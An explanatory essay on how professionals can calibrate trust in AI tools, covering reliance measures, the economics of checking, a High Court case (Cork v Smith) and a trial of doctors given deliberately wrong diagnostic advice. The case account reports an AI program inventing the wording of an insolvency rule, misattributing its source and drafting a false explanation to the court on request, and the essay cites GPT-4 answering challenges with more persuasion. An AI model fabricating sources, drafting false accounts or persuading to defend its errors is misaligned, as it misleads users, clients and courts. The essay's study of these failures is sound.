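# How professionals should calibrate trust in AI tools they cannot fully evaluate

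## What calibrated trust means when a tool cannot be fully checked

Trust in a tool is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do on each task. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea by studying autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. It now concerns many more people, including lawyers who draft filings with language models (AI systems that generate text), doctors who read scans with help from image classifiers, actuaries who set prices with machine-learning methods, and officials who act on computer records. These people are responsible for the work even when a tool produced it. Most of them cannot inspect how the tool arrives at an output, and some cannot tell whether an output is right without redoing the work themselves.

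### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on why people use automated systems badly. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, meaning that she acts on the output. People usually rely more on systems they trust more, but not always. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a trainee may think poorly of a tool but use it because the firm expects it. A staff survey about trust is therefore weak evidence of how staff use the tool.

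Over-reliance, or automation bias, means trusting a tool so much that one accepts a wrong output or misses a problem the tool did not flag. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who put the benefits of automated controllers at risk by refusing to use them.

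Lee and See use several measures to describe how well trust fits a tool. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the tool's actual capability. A person overtrusts the tool when trust exceeds capability and distrusts it when trust falls short. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who calls two tools "fairly reliable" when one is right 60% of the time and the other 99% has poor resolution.

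*Functional specificity* is the degree to which a person trusts each of a tool's functions separately. Suppose a legal research tool summarises judgments correctly 98% of the time and cites authorities correctly 72% of the time. A solicitor who uses both functions equally and expects each to be correct 85% of the time is right on average but wrong about each function, so she checks the summaries too much and the citations too little.

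*Temporal specificity* applies the same idea to time, so trust should change when the tool or the situation changes. This is hard when suppliers keep updating their products. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) points out that a language model's performance is often unstable even within one named version. A lawyer's good experience with a tool in March may be a poor guide to how well it will work in June.

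### Two rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. As Williams sets out, one can measure it for a given tool and task by the share of correct outputs the user accepts and the share of wrong outputs the user rejects.

In an invented example, a tool produces 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. Asha accepts nearly every output, while Ben tries to tell the good ones from the bad.

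| | Outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 98 | 89 (99%) | 1 (10%) | 90 |
| Ben | 85 | 83 (92%) | 8 (80%) | 91 |

Asha and Ben are almost equally accurate overall, with 90 and 91 correct judgements respectively. But Asha acts on nine wrong outputs, while Ben acts on two. In exchange, Ben discards seven good outputs and redoes the work. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

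Ben could not have got these results through suspicion alone. If he had rejected 15 outputs at random, he would have accepted the same number as in the table, but on average he would have kept only 85% of the right ones and caught 15% of the wrong ones. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who accepts and rejects without regard to content. Ben's add up to 172%, and the excess over 100 roughly measures how well he tells right outputs from wrong ones.

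Researchers have been slow to measure reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure can distinguish a careful user from one who just goes along with a good tool. The review also covers an objection Schemmer and colleagues raised in 2023, that a person who accepts a correct output may already have held the same view. To find out whether someone weighed the advice, the experimenter has to record their answer before showing them the tool's. The informative cases are those where the two answers differ, because they show whether the person switched to the tool's answer when it was right and kept their own when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step design.

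Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. The measure of calibrated trust is reasonably sound, but these studies provide very little evidence of how practising lawyers, doctors or actuaries would score on it.

### Three limits on evaluation

People say that they "cannot check" an AI tool in at least three different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

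**The output can be checked, but checking takes time, money and skill.** A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, but other kinds of error are much harder to find. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling authority that the draft leaves out. A reader can test what the draft includes, but the only way to find an omission is to do the research that the tool was supposed to save. Most rules ask for a careful reading of the draft, which doesn't reveal omissions.

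Some AI outputs can be checked only against a later outcome or across many cases. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default. If the borrower repays, that doesn't show the model was wrong, but 300 defaults among a thousand such borrowers would. Those outcomes may take years to arrive.

Using such a tool may not teach people how far to trust it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), tested this with 418 members of the UK public. Each judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map of the image. Their calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. One group had first seen that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a great deal. That warning helped them judge single cases but made no reliable difference to their trust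 in the system as a whole. Fifteen cases is a short run, and the participants were not clinicians. Perhaps more importantly, only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants had hardly anything to learn from. Many professionals also never learn whether their tools were right.

Better tools make this problem worse because rare errors take longer to show up. According to *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, an auditor needs a minimum number of cases with known answers, roughly one divided by the error rate, to detect that a tool's stated confidence is off by as much as the error rate itself. For a tool that makes one error in a thousand cases, the minimum is about a thousand. The exact theorem deserves caution until others have checked it, but ordinary sampling arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion.

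**The method is unfamiliar to the user.** Someone else could evaluate the tool, but the user can't. An actuary trained on classical regression may not know what would make a neural network's price unreliable, while a colleague with the right background could list the warning signs in an afternoon. Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust: *performance* (what the tool has done so far), *process* (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and *purpose* (what its designers meant it for). A user who doesn't understand the method lacks the process information and must rely on the track record and the supplier's description. Lee and See report that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be volatile. Such trust also gives the user no way to foresee where the tool will fail.

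A single tool often has several of these limits, and each needs a different remedy. If checking is too slow or expensive, more time for checking and more money will solve the problem. They won't help with a prediction whose outcome is two years away, which requires keeping records and waiting. If none of the staff understand the tool's method, a manager who tells them to "review carefully" changes nothing. They need training, or a reviewer who already has it.

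### When a check is worth its cost

For outputs that a professional can check at a cost, there is a simple rule. A check pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × cost of a missed error > cost of the check.

The average loss a check prevents is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check finds and the cost of an error that slips through. Suppose a check takes £50 of a solicitor's time and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error costs £10,000. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × £10,000 = £400, so it is clearly worth doing. If the tool is wrong 0.1% of the time, the figure is £8, and checking every output wastes an average of £42 per output.

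Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version. In their model the net value of checking with effort *s* is

(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s).

The first term is the chance that the AI is wrong, and φ(s) is the chance that effort *s* uncovers the error. The square bracket is the value of finding the error. It adds the benefit *b* of success to the avoided loss *ℓ* of failure, multiplies the sum by the chance p_w that the worker then gets it right herself, and subtracts the cost C_w of redoing the job. The last term is the cost of checking. The simple rule is the special case in which correction is free and always works. If redoing the solicitor's work costs £500 and succeeds nine times in ten, catching an error is worth £8,500 instead of £10,000, and the check at a 5% error rate is worth £340 before subtracting its own cost.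 The adjustment matters little here, but it matters a lot when the professional is not much better at the task than the tool.

The model also assumes that checking has diminishing returns, because people find the obvious mistakes in the first few minutes and then have to work harder to find fewer. So there is usually an option between no check and a complete one.

Huang and colleagues also show that over-delegation can follow from incentives alone, without laziness or misplaced faith in the technology. Suppose an error missed with the 5% tool costs the firm £10,000, but the employee bears only £500 of that, in embarrassment or a lost bonus. For her, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £500 = £20 and costs £50 of her time, so she skips it, although it is worth £400 to her employer. Small differences in workers' skill at spotting errors can also produce sharply different choices about what to delegate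 and what to verify. These results are theoretical, with an illustrative application to data, and how much real over-reliance they explain is an open question. But they suggest that telling staff to be vigilant will achieve little if the firm gives them neither the time nor a reason to check.

Applying the rule requires an error rate, which often nobody knows. In the solicitor's case the break-even point is £50 ÷ (0.8 × £10,000), which is 0.625%, or one error in 160 outputs. If she knows only that the rate is between 0.1% and 5%, she can't tell whether to check, because under the rule checking is worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.1%. A supplier's overall accuracy figure is not enough, since she needs the rate for this task on her kind of documents. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below one in 160, she would have to check about 480 outputs and find no errors, which would cost about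 £24,000. A user who stops checking because the tool seems good also stops collecting the evidence that would show her if it got worse. While the rate is unknown, each check also helps her decide whether to check in future, a benefit the formula leaves out.

Not knowing the tool's error rate matters less when a missed error would cost either a great deal or very little. If it would cost £1 million, the break-even rate falls to one in 16,000, and she should check under any plausible assumption about the error rate. If it would cost £20, she can skip the check.

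Most professional work falls between those extremes, where the missing numbers are an obstacle. Williams reviewed all the rules and guidance on AI in the New York court system and found that they assume evidence nobody has gathered about how often each tool fails at each legal task, how badly, and how detectably. The American Bar Association lets lawyers verify less when prior testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, but few lawyers can run such a test. Williams lists a lawyer's options when verification is expensive. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, or split it up and use the tool only on the parts where she knows its reliability and can verify the result. She can also verify everything and give up the savings, or verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and sign. These options are not very satisfying, but splitting up the task seems underrated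 because it replaces a question about the whole tool with smaller ones that may have answers.

### Relying on advice that has no known right answer

Some questions, such as which supplier a company should pursue or which of two points a report should lead with, have no answer to look up, now or later. A manager who takes a language model's advice on such a question may never find out whether it was good, and there is no defined error rate for advice of this kind.

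In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (an LLM is a large language model), Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose asking instead over what range of circumstances a recommendation holds. They take the word "warrant" from philosophy, where it means the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge. A recommendation has *no warrant* if the situation described does not support it. It has *conditional warrant* if it holds for that situation in general but fails in some more specific version of it. It has *basic warrant* if it holds in all the reasonable specific versions but fails in some broader or neighbouring situation, and *strong warrant* if it holds in those situations too.

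Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour. In one of their examples, the question is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They ask the model the same question ten more times, then reword it without altering the decision, such as by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. Next they narrow the question (to engineering students, say), and finally they widen or shift it (to high-school students). If the advice reverses under repetition or rewording, it counts as having no warrant. Warrant is conditional if the advice first reverses when the question narrows, basic if it reverses only when the question widens or shifts, and strong if it never reverses. A conditional result is perhaps the most useful to a professional, because it identifies the fact she needs to establish before acting.

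Vardi and Sedoc tested the procedure on 100 everyday either-or questions with seven models and compared the results with the answers of 63 online participants. Participants agreed with each other more on questions with higher warrant. This link was statistically significant for six of the seven models, with moderate rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. In a second test, they used 40 questions that they or subject experts had already sorted into the four categories. Outside experts reviewed the question sets that Vardi and Sedoc wrote themselves. Average warrant followed the prior ordering in all six models tested, and the result was statistically significant in five. The share of questions placed in exactly the same category as before ranged from 30% for the weakest model to 60% for the strongest. Where the experts had named a better option, the model's advice agreed with theirs in every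 case rated above "no warrant".

The procedure also reveals inconsistency that asking a model for its confidence does not. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, two models gave their confidence as 100%, then reversed their answers when the question was repeated and reworded.

That is encouraging for a new measure, but agreement among lay people is an odd standard for good advice, since people can agree on something false. The participants split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while two of the models gave an answer with strong warrant. The study provides no way to tell which group is the better guide on that question.

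A more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might earn strong warrant for everything it recommends, and that a finite set of test questions can miss the one variation that would have reversed the advice. Wang makes a more general argument about methods that estimate the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy using only the model's own signals, with no known answers. For any such method, a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce identical signals, so the method must misjudge at least one of them. This is a worst-case result and does not show that typical models behave this way. It does mean that the warrant tests rely on the assumption that a model's bad advice tends to be unstable. That is true of some bad advice, but not of advice that reflects a bias the model absorbed in training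 and applies everywhere.

No one has yet tested whether people who see these ratings make better decisions, which is what a professional would most want to know. Vardi and Sedoc leave that test to future work. It will be awkward because the two rates of appropriate reliance require correct answers, and the method is meant for questions that lack them. The method also handles only choices between two options so far.

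A professional can run a rough version of this test by hand in a few minutes by swapping the order of the options and asking again. If the advice flips, it gives her no reason to prefer either option. She learns less if the advice stays the same, and she still needs other grounds for acting on it, such as the tool's record on similar questions with known answers, or the opinion of a colleague who did not see the output first. Vardi and Sedoc add that the same rating may be enough for a low-stakes decision she can reverse next week but too little for one she cannot reverse.

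## The invented insolvency rule that passed three solicitors

Professionals sometimes rely on AI output without checking it, even when a check would take only minutes. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a High Court judgment from London, describes how the law firm Pinsent Masons sent the court a letter quoting an insolvency rule that a language model had invented. The real rule is free to read on the government's website, legislation.gov.uk, but apparently none of the three solicitors who wrote or approved the letter checked it there.

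The judge was deciding only whether the lawyers' conduct called for further action, and made no final findings of fact. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and the firm did not submit a statement from the most junior of the three solicitors. The account comes from statements by the two supervisors and the firm's compliance officer, internal emails and messages, and 59 pages of the junior solicitor's chats with an AI program the firm was piloting.

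### The first letter

When an insolvency practitioner moves to a new firm, a court can transfer all his cases to a colleague with a single "block transfer order". Nobody opposes applications for these orders, and judges nearly always decide them on paper. The March 2026 application in this case covered a few companies in administration or voluntary liquidation. It included a request to release the departing practitioner from liability for his work on those cases.

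The Insolvency Act 1986 clearly gives courts this power in administrations. But when a court removes a liquidator, the Act leaves his release to the Secretary of State, and the judge knew of no other provision that expressly gave courts the power. On 20 March the court office passed on the judge's question about where the power came from.

The junior associate, a recently qualified solicitor, put the question to the AI program the same day. One of its early suggestions was Rule 12.39 of the Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016, which it described as a rule about block transfers. The real Rule 12.39 is about opening and inspecting court files. The associate then asked about Rule 12.37, under which the firm had made the application. The program replied that paragraph 12.37(5) expressly covered the release of the outgoing office-holder. The real paragraph only sets out who may apply when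 the outgoing office-holder is an administrator.

When the associate asked for the exact wording, the program generated a passage that read like a statutory rule. It had two lettered parts, the first of which was the release of the outgoing office-holder. Below the passage was a warning to verify the wording on legislation.gov.uk before using it in court. The associate then emailed the senior associate to say that Rule 12.37(5) contained the express power the court wanted, and included the invented text in bold. The email did not mention the warning or that the answer came from an AI program.

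On 30 March, back from a holiday, the associate asked the program to draft a letter to the court. The letter went out the same afternoon.

| Time | What happened on 30 March |
|---|---|
| Soon after noon | The junior associate sends the draft to both supervisors |
| 1.10pm | The partner replies that the documents look "good to go" |
| 2.10pm | The senior associate confirms that the letter is "fine" |
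| 2.27pm | The junior associate asks the program again what Rule 12.37(5) says, and gets the same invented text with another warning |
| 2.42pm | The program's last reply recommends looking up the real wording and quoting that |
| 2.51pm | The junior associate files the letter |

Between 2.27pm and 2.42pm the associate also asked the program to search for the rule. It failed to retrieve the text and again recommended legislation.gov.uk. The associate then said the passage was more of a paraphrase and asked whether to reword it. The reply strongly recommended quoting the verified text, noting that the court would look at the source and that checking would take only a few minutes.

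The associate filed the letter nine minutes after that reply. They had removed the quotation marks but left the passage in italics after the words "which provides as follows". On the evidence, neither supervisor heard about this last exchange.

### Why nobody looked up the rule

The junior associate's reasons are unknown. The judge suspected that the associate had a misguided faith in the program, but could not understand why someone with that faith would ignore its advice to check. The judge also struggled to see how the associate could honestly have believed the letter if they had looked up the rule before filing it. The judge therefore made the more favourable assumption that the associate had never looked up the rule.

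The judge also raised the possibility that the associate did not realise there was no reasoning behind the passage. The warnings rightly advised checking the passage, but they may have encouraged that mistake by understating what was wrong with it. The first cast doubt on the exact wording but presented the substance as correct. The second suggested checking whether anyone had amended the rule since 2016. Someone who believed these warnings would have expected to find a rule on legislation.gov.uk that differed by a few words, and might have decided under time pressure that the difference did not matter.

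The senior associate had more reason than most to be suspicious. Once, when a court had not granted release to liquidators, she had searched the Insolvency Act for an express power and found none. But she had also seen other courts grant release, so it seemed plausible that the junior associate had found something she had missed, and she didn't read the rule.

The judge started from a similar position but checked the rule. The judge had looked at that chapter of the Rules from time to time without noticing any such power, so was taken aback by the letter and looked up the paragraph, first online and then in a practitioner text. A search of the Rules for phrases from the passage found nothing. Neither the judge nor the senior associate had come across the power before, which was evidence against the new rule. But the senior associate needed an answer for the court, and this one also explained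 a practice she had seen. When a tool or a junior colleague quickly finds what experienced people could not, that finding is probably the first thing to look up.

The partner assumed the quotation was genuine, and he accepts that he should have checked it. The judge thought that both supervisors might have expected a qualified solicitor to present words as a quotation from statute only after finding them in an authoritative source. Before language models, this was a fairly safe assumption. People misremember rules, but they rarely write a whole paragraph of one by accident, so convincing statutory language suggested that somebody had copied it from the statute. Now that a program can produce such language in seconds, the wording is no longer good evidence that anyone did.

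Neither supervisor knew that AI had produced this one. The senior associate knew that the junior associate sometimes used AI but did not consider that possibility here. She says she did not know at the time that such tools hallucinate.

She also did not review the final letter closely, because the partner had already checked it. He had not read the rule, so the letter had two approvals but nobody had compared it with its source. Reviewers who rely on each other give less protection than the same number working independently.

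Pinsent Masons already had a policy that should have prevented this. It warned staff that AI output can be believable but entirely fabricated, and it made them responsible for fact-checking all of it. It also required a suitably qualified person to check client work produced with AI "in the usual way". That wording may have contributed to the failure, since neither supervisor's usual check included looking up a colleague's quotation. The clauses quoted in the judgment also don't require lawyers to tell a supervisor that AI produced the research.

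Williams reports a similar failure in an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations anyway. Williams attributes the failure to the policy, which didn't specify how much verification the tool and task required.

That explanation fits Pinsent Masons less well. Suppose that looking up the rule costs £20 of a solicitor's time and that a false quotation in a letter to the court costs the firm £10,000. Looking it up will certainly reveal an invented rule, so the check is worthwhile if more than one quotation in 500 is wrong. In research cited by Williams, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Newer tools may be far better, but they would have to improve enormously before skipping the check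 made sense. The firm lacked a routine that required somebody to open the rule.

In contested litigation, the other side's lawyers might have caught the mistake. This application had no opposing lawyers, and Mullen stresses how vulnerable that leaves the court to such errors. Judges fit these applications in among other paperwork, with no time set aside for them. The error came to light because this judge knew the rules well enough to be surprised by the invented one.

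### The second letter and the outcome

On 14 April the court told the firm that the words did not appear in the Rules and asked it to explain. Mullen suggests that a truthful explanation and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs.

The junior associate took the court's email to the AI program and eventually pasted in the full text of Rule 12.37. The program now correctly replied that the quoted wording was not in the rule, and recommended acknowledging this frankly and withdrawing the assertion. The associate instead asked it to explain why the firm had referred to paragraph (5). The program wrote an explanation, although the only actual reason was that it had invented the paragraph's contents.

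Meanwhile the senior associate asked the junior associate in a Teams message where the wording had come from, and said that if it was a summary, the letter needed to make that clear. The junior associate replied that it was. The senior associate then said the letter should describe it as a summary conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z". The junior associate pasted her message into the chat, and the program replaced X, Y and Z with provisions.

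The finished letter to the court said that the words were a summary of several parts of Rule 12.37 and had never been meant as a direct quotation. The judge could not accept this.

This was the best chance to find the mistake, because someone with authority was asking the right person about it. But she asked "Is this a summary?", which was easy to agree to. A request to see the page it came from would have been very hard to answer. She has since said that she was fixated on explaining the junior associate's approach to the court when she should have talked to them about what had happened. We don't know whether the junior associate felt able to admit a mistake. The partner did not see the second letter before it went out.

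The judge ordered the letters' author and the responsible partner to file witness statements, and held a hearing on 18 May. Mullen accepted that neither supervisor had meant to mislead the court and that their statements were frank. But he concluded that both should have checked the quotation and that supervision appeared to have failed. Negligence alone does not justify proceedings for contempt of court, which require that a person knew a statement was false or did not honestly believe it.

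The junior associate's case was harder. The judge thought the later chats could be read as an attempt to create a cover story. But the associate had also typed that they did not want to mislead, and had copied the senior associate's messages into the program without apparent thought, which suggested carelessness more than dishonesty. The judge decided it would be disproportionate to pursue contempt further because the harm was limited, the associate was inexperienced, and the court would first have had to invite the associate's evidence.

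The judgment served as a public admonishment of the firm, the partner and the senior associate. It does not name the junior associate, who would first have had to be given a chance to respond. The judge left any further action to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales and to which the firm had already referred itself. The clients got the substance of the order they wanted, and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs. According to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*, the firm apologised unreservedly to the court and said it was strengthening its processes and oversight.

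### The duty to check

The three solicitors failed to meet a duty that Sharp (2025) had already set out in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, nine months before the first letter. That judgment dealt with two cases in which lawyers had put false material before a court after actual or suspected use of generative AI. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work, which includes advising clients as well as addressing a court. The sources Sharp lists are the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

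The duty covers lawyers who do the research themselves and those who rely on a colleague who used AI for it. Sharp compares this with a lawyer's existing responsibility for a trainee's work or for something found through an internet search. The second part is demanding for supervisors, who may not know which work involved AI. The partner and senior associate at Pinsent Masons didn't know, and the judge still held that they should have checked. A supervisor who looks up quotations only when a colleague declares AI use is therefore taking a risk.

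Heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators must also take "practical and effective measures" to make sure every lawyer understands and meets these obligations, and Sharp warns that courts may ask in future cases whether they have done so. RPC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risks for Litigation Lawyers* notes that the court considered existing guidance insufficient on its own. The court urged the Law Society, which represents solicitors, and two barristers' bodies, the Bar Council and the Council of the Inns of Court, to work out quickly what else was needed.

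The regulator, the SRA, followed with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), on 17 August. Citing both judgments, the SRA tells solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence for putting false citations before a court. Supervisors can also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review, and firms must have effective systems for supervising client work. The SRA's other main concern is confidentiality, because some staff have entered client information into public AI tools. Solicitors who fail to have proper regard to the notice risk disciplinary action.

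The notice leaves firms to decide how to meet these standards. The SRA gives slightly more detail in its revised supervision guidance, as described in Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In one example, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work every few months, which the SRA would not regard as effective. Frequent review would not have been enough at Pinsent Masons, though, where both supervisors looked at the first letter within about two hours of receiving it.

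It is hard to tell how much these duties change behaviour. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, the Law Gazette reports, and some investigations are still open. We can't calculate an error rate from this, because nobody knows how many documents solicitors prepared with AI or how many mistakes went unnoticed. *Cork v Smith* shows that a court ruling, an office policy and repeated on-screen warnings can all fail together. We can't infer from the case how often these safeguards work, because judgments don't record the false citations that lawyers catch and delete.

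More specifically, Mullen suggests that supervisors make clear to junior lawyers that they must check every reference an AI tool gives them. Junior lawyers should also say, when reporting their research, whether they used AI and whether they checked its output. This is sensible, but it depends on the junior lawyer's candour. A stronger version would be to attach the relevant page of the statute or judgment to every quotation, however it was found. The AI program had suggested attaching an extract of the rule to the letter. To do that, the associate would have had to look up the rule, and the supervisors would have had the real text in front of them. No study has compared these routines, but attaching the source takes little effort and works even if the supervisor has never heard of hallucinations.

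### Asking the tool about its own answer

The junior associate tried to check the passage by repeatedly asking the program about it, but the transcripts show that this achieved little.

The program gave the same wording when asked a second time, but this did not confirm the rule, because the conversation already included a draft letter containing the passage, which the program could copy. The invented rule could easily have passed a test of whether advice stays stable under repetition, like the one Vardi and Sedoc propose for questions without known answers. There is no reason to settle for such a test when a question has an authoritative source.

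When asked where the quotation came from, the program's reply wrongly attributed it to the associate's own message. The associate had asked the program to mention the power in the letter, but only because the program had generated the rule ten days earlier.

On 14 April, after the court had pointed out that the words appeared nowhere in the Rules, the program attributed them to paragraph (8) of the same rule. The real paragraph (8) is about a schedule that must accompany the application.

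The program first gave a correct account when the associate pasted in the whole rule, which allowed it to compare the quotation with the source. Until then it had been generating text about a rule it did not have. A tool can be useful for this kind of comparison, particularly when the source is hundreds of pages long, though a single paragraph is quicker to read directly. The user still has to obtain the source independently and read the passages the tool points to.

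Following any one of the program's warnings would have prevented the first letter. But a warning helps a user decide which answers to check only if it appears more often beside wrong answers than right ones. The transcripts don't show whether this program attached the same warnings to correct quotations. If it did, they were a reminder to check everything, not evidence that this rule in particular was wrong. Users also get used to warnings that appear every time.

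Challenging a tool can make matters worse. Randazzo and colleagues found that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged GPT-4's answers, the model responded with more persuasion. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may respond differently.

The program at Pinsent Masons mostly did respond differently, with advice to check and sometimes with disagreement. When the associate asked it to reword the second letter on the basis that the firm had not presented the passage as a quotation, its reply included the objection that "which provides as follows" did exactly that. The problem in this case was compliance, because the same reply came with a draft stating, as the associate had asked, that the firm had not intended a direct quotation. The court received that statement without the objection.

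Newer models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the British public did, and by 5.6 points more than persuaders who had come through a four-round knockout tournament. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and were measuring attitudes, so the result does not show that a legal research tool will defend its own mistakes. It does suggest that a professional should not treat a convincing reply as evidence that an answer is right.

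### Errors that a citation check misses

Looking up Rule 12.37(5) would have exposed the invented rule at once, because the real paragraph is about something else. A quick check that a source exists misses many other errors.

In the same chats, the associate asked the program what section 173 of the Insolvency Act provides. The program replied that, under section 173(2)(b), the court may determine when the release of a liquidator removed by the court takes effect. Section 173(2)(b) exists and does deal with removal by the court, but it gives that decision to the Secretary of State. The judge was asking about this very point. A solicitor who confirmed only that the provision exists and concerns release would have missed the error.

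Sharp describes a similar error in *Ayinde*. The barrister's written grounds stated that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide interim accommodation while it reviews a homelessness decision, but the section provides only that the council "may" do so. The same document cited a non-existent case, *El Gendi*, under a real citation number that belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. Someone who only checked that the number was genuine would have accepted the citation. That check falls short of the SRA's standard, which is that solicitors should be assured that each case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. To meet it, a solicitor has to read each source alongside the sentence it supports.

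Qualifications can also disappear when people redraft a text. Suppose a judgment holds that a court may extend a deadline in exceptional circumstances. A research note records this accurately, but a shorter version for the client says "the court can extend the deadline", with the same citation. Someone who checks only that the judgment deals with extending deadlines will find the citation correct, but the client now believes that a late filing will probably be fine. A language model asked to make a draft shorter or more confident can easily drop a phrase like "in exceptional circumstances", and people drop such phrases too.

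At Pinsent Masons, the lost qualifications were about the research itself. On 20 March the program had generated a warning that the wording might not be exact. It had also suggested acknowledging to the court a gap in the legislation that the court's general powers would have to fill. The junior associate's email left out both points and presented the matter as settled by an express power. The letter to the court repeated this claim and gave the invented text as proof. The supervisors saw only the email and the drafts, which didn't show that anything was missing. Williams calls this an error of omission.

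However, the missing warning was much easier to recover than a missing legal authority, because it was still in the chat, whereas an overlooked case may take hours of research to find. If the junior associate had forwarded the program's answer with the email, the senior associate would have learned in a minute that it came from an AI tool and that nobody had verified it. Where the chat is too long to read, a reviewer can ask for the original answer to the main question and check whether words such as "may", "arguably" and "unverified" are missing from the final wording.

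The second letter is the most awkward example because the senior associate did look up the provisions it cited to check that they were accurate. She was confused about why it mentioned Rule 12.37(5), but she approved it as urgent. The letter was misleading because it gave a false account of how the firm had drafted the first one, which no legal database could have revealed. The program had marked the account for review, with a note that the solicitors should check that it matched the actual drafting process. The evidence that the account was false was in the firm's own chat records, which it produced after the judge had ordered an explanation.

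## Doctors who were given wrong advice by a language model

The senior associate at Pinsent Masons says she did not know that AI tools hallucinate. By contrast, all 44 doctors in a trial in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They still did worse when some of the advice available to them was wrong. Checking that advice was also harder for them than for the solicitors, who could read Rule 12.37 on legislation.gov.uk, because no authoritative source lists what is wrong with a particular patient.

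Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The results appear in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025).

### The trial

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to get unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's public registry entry as reproduced on the website MedPath, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order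 so that nobody could detect a pattern.

Nobody had to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants did, with little difference between the groups.

For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which group each answer came from.

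| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The last column includes a statistical adjustment, so its figures are larger than the simple gaps between the averages.

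The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it scored about 62% for the most likely diagnosis on the other three, compared with about 90% for doctors who saw unaltered advice. The drop was probably larger among doctors who opened the advice, since the average includes those who never did.

The two rows of the table may mostly measure the same thing. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, gives up to two points for the most likely diagnosis and up to six for the next steps. The entry that MedPath reproduces gives up to 18 points for the diagnosis and up to three for the next steps. Under the second scheme, a doctor who picks the wrong diagnosis gets a poor overall score even if the rest of her reasoning is good.

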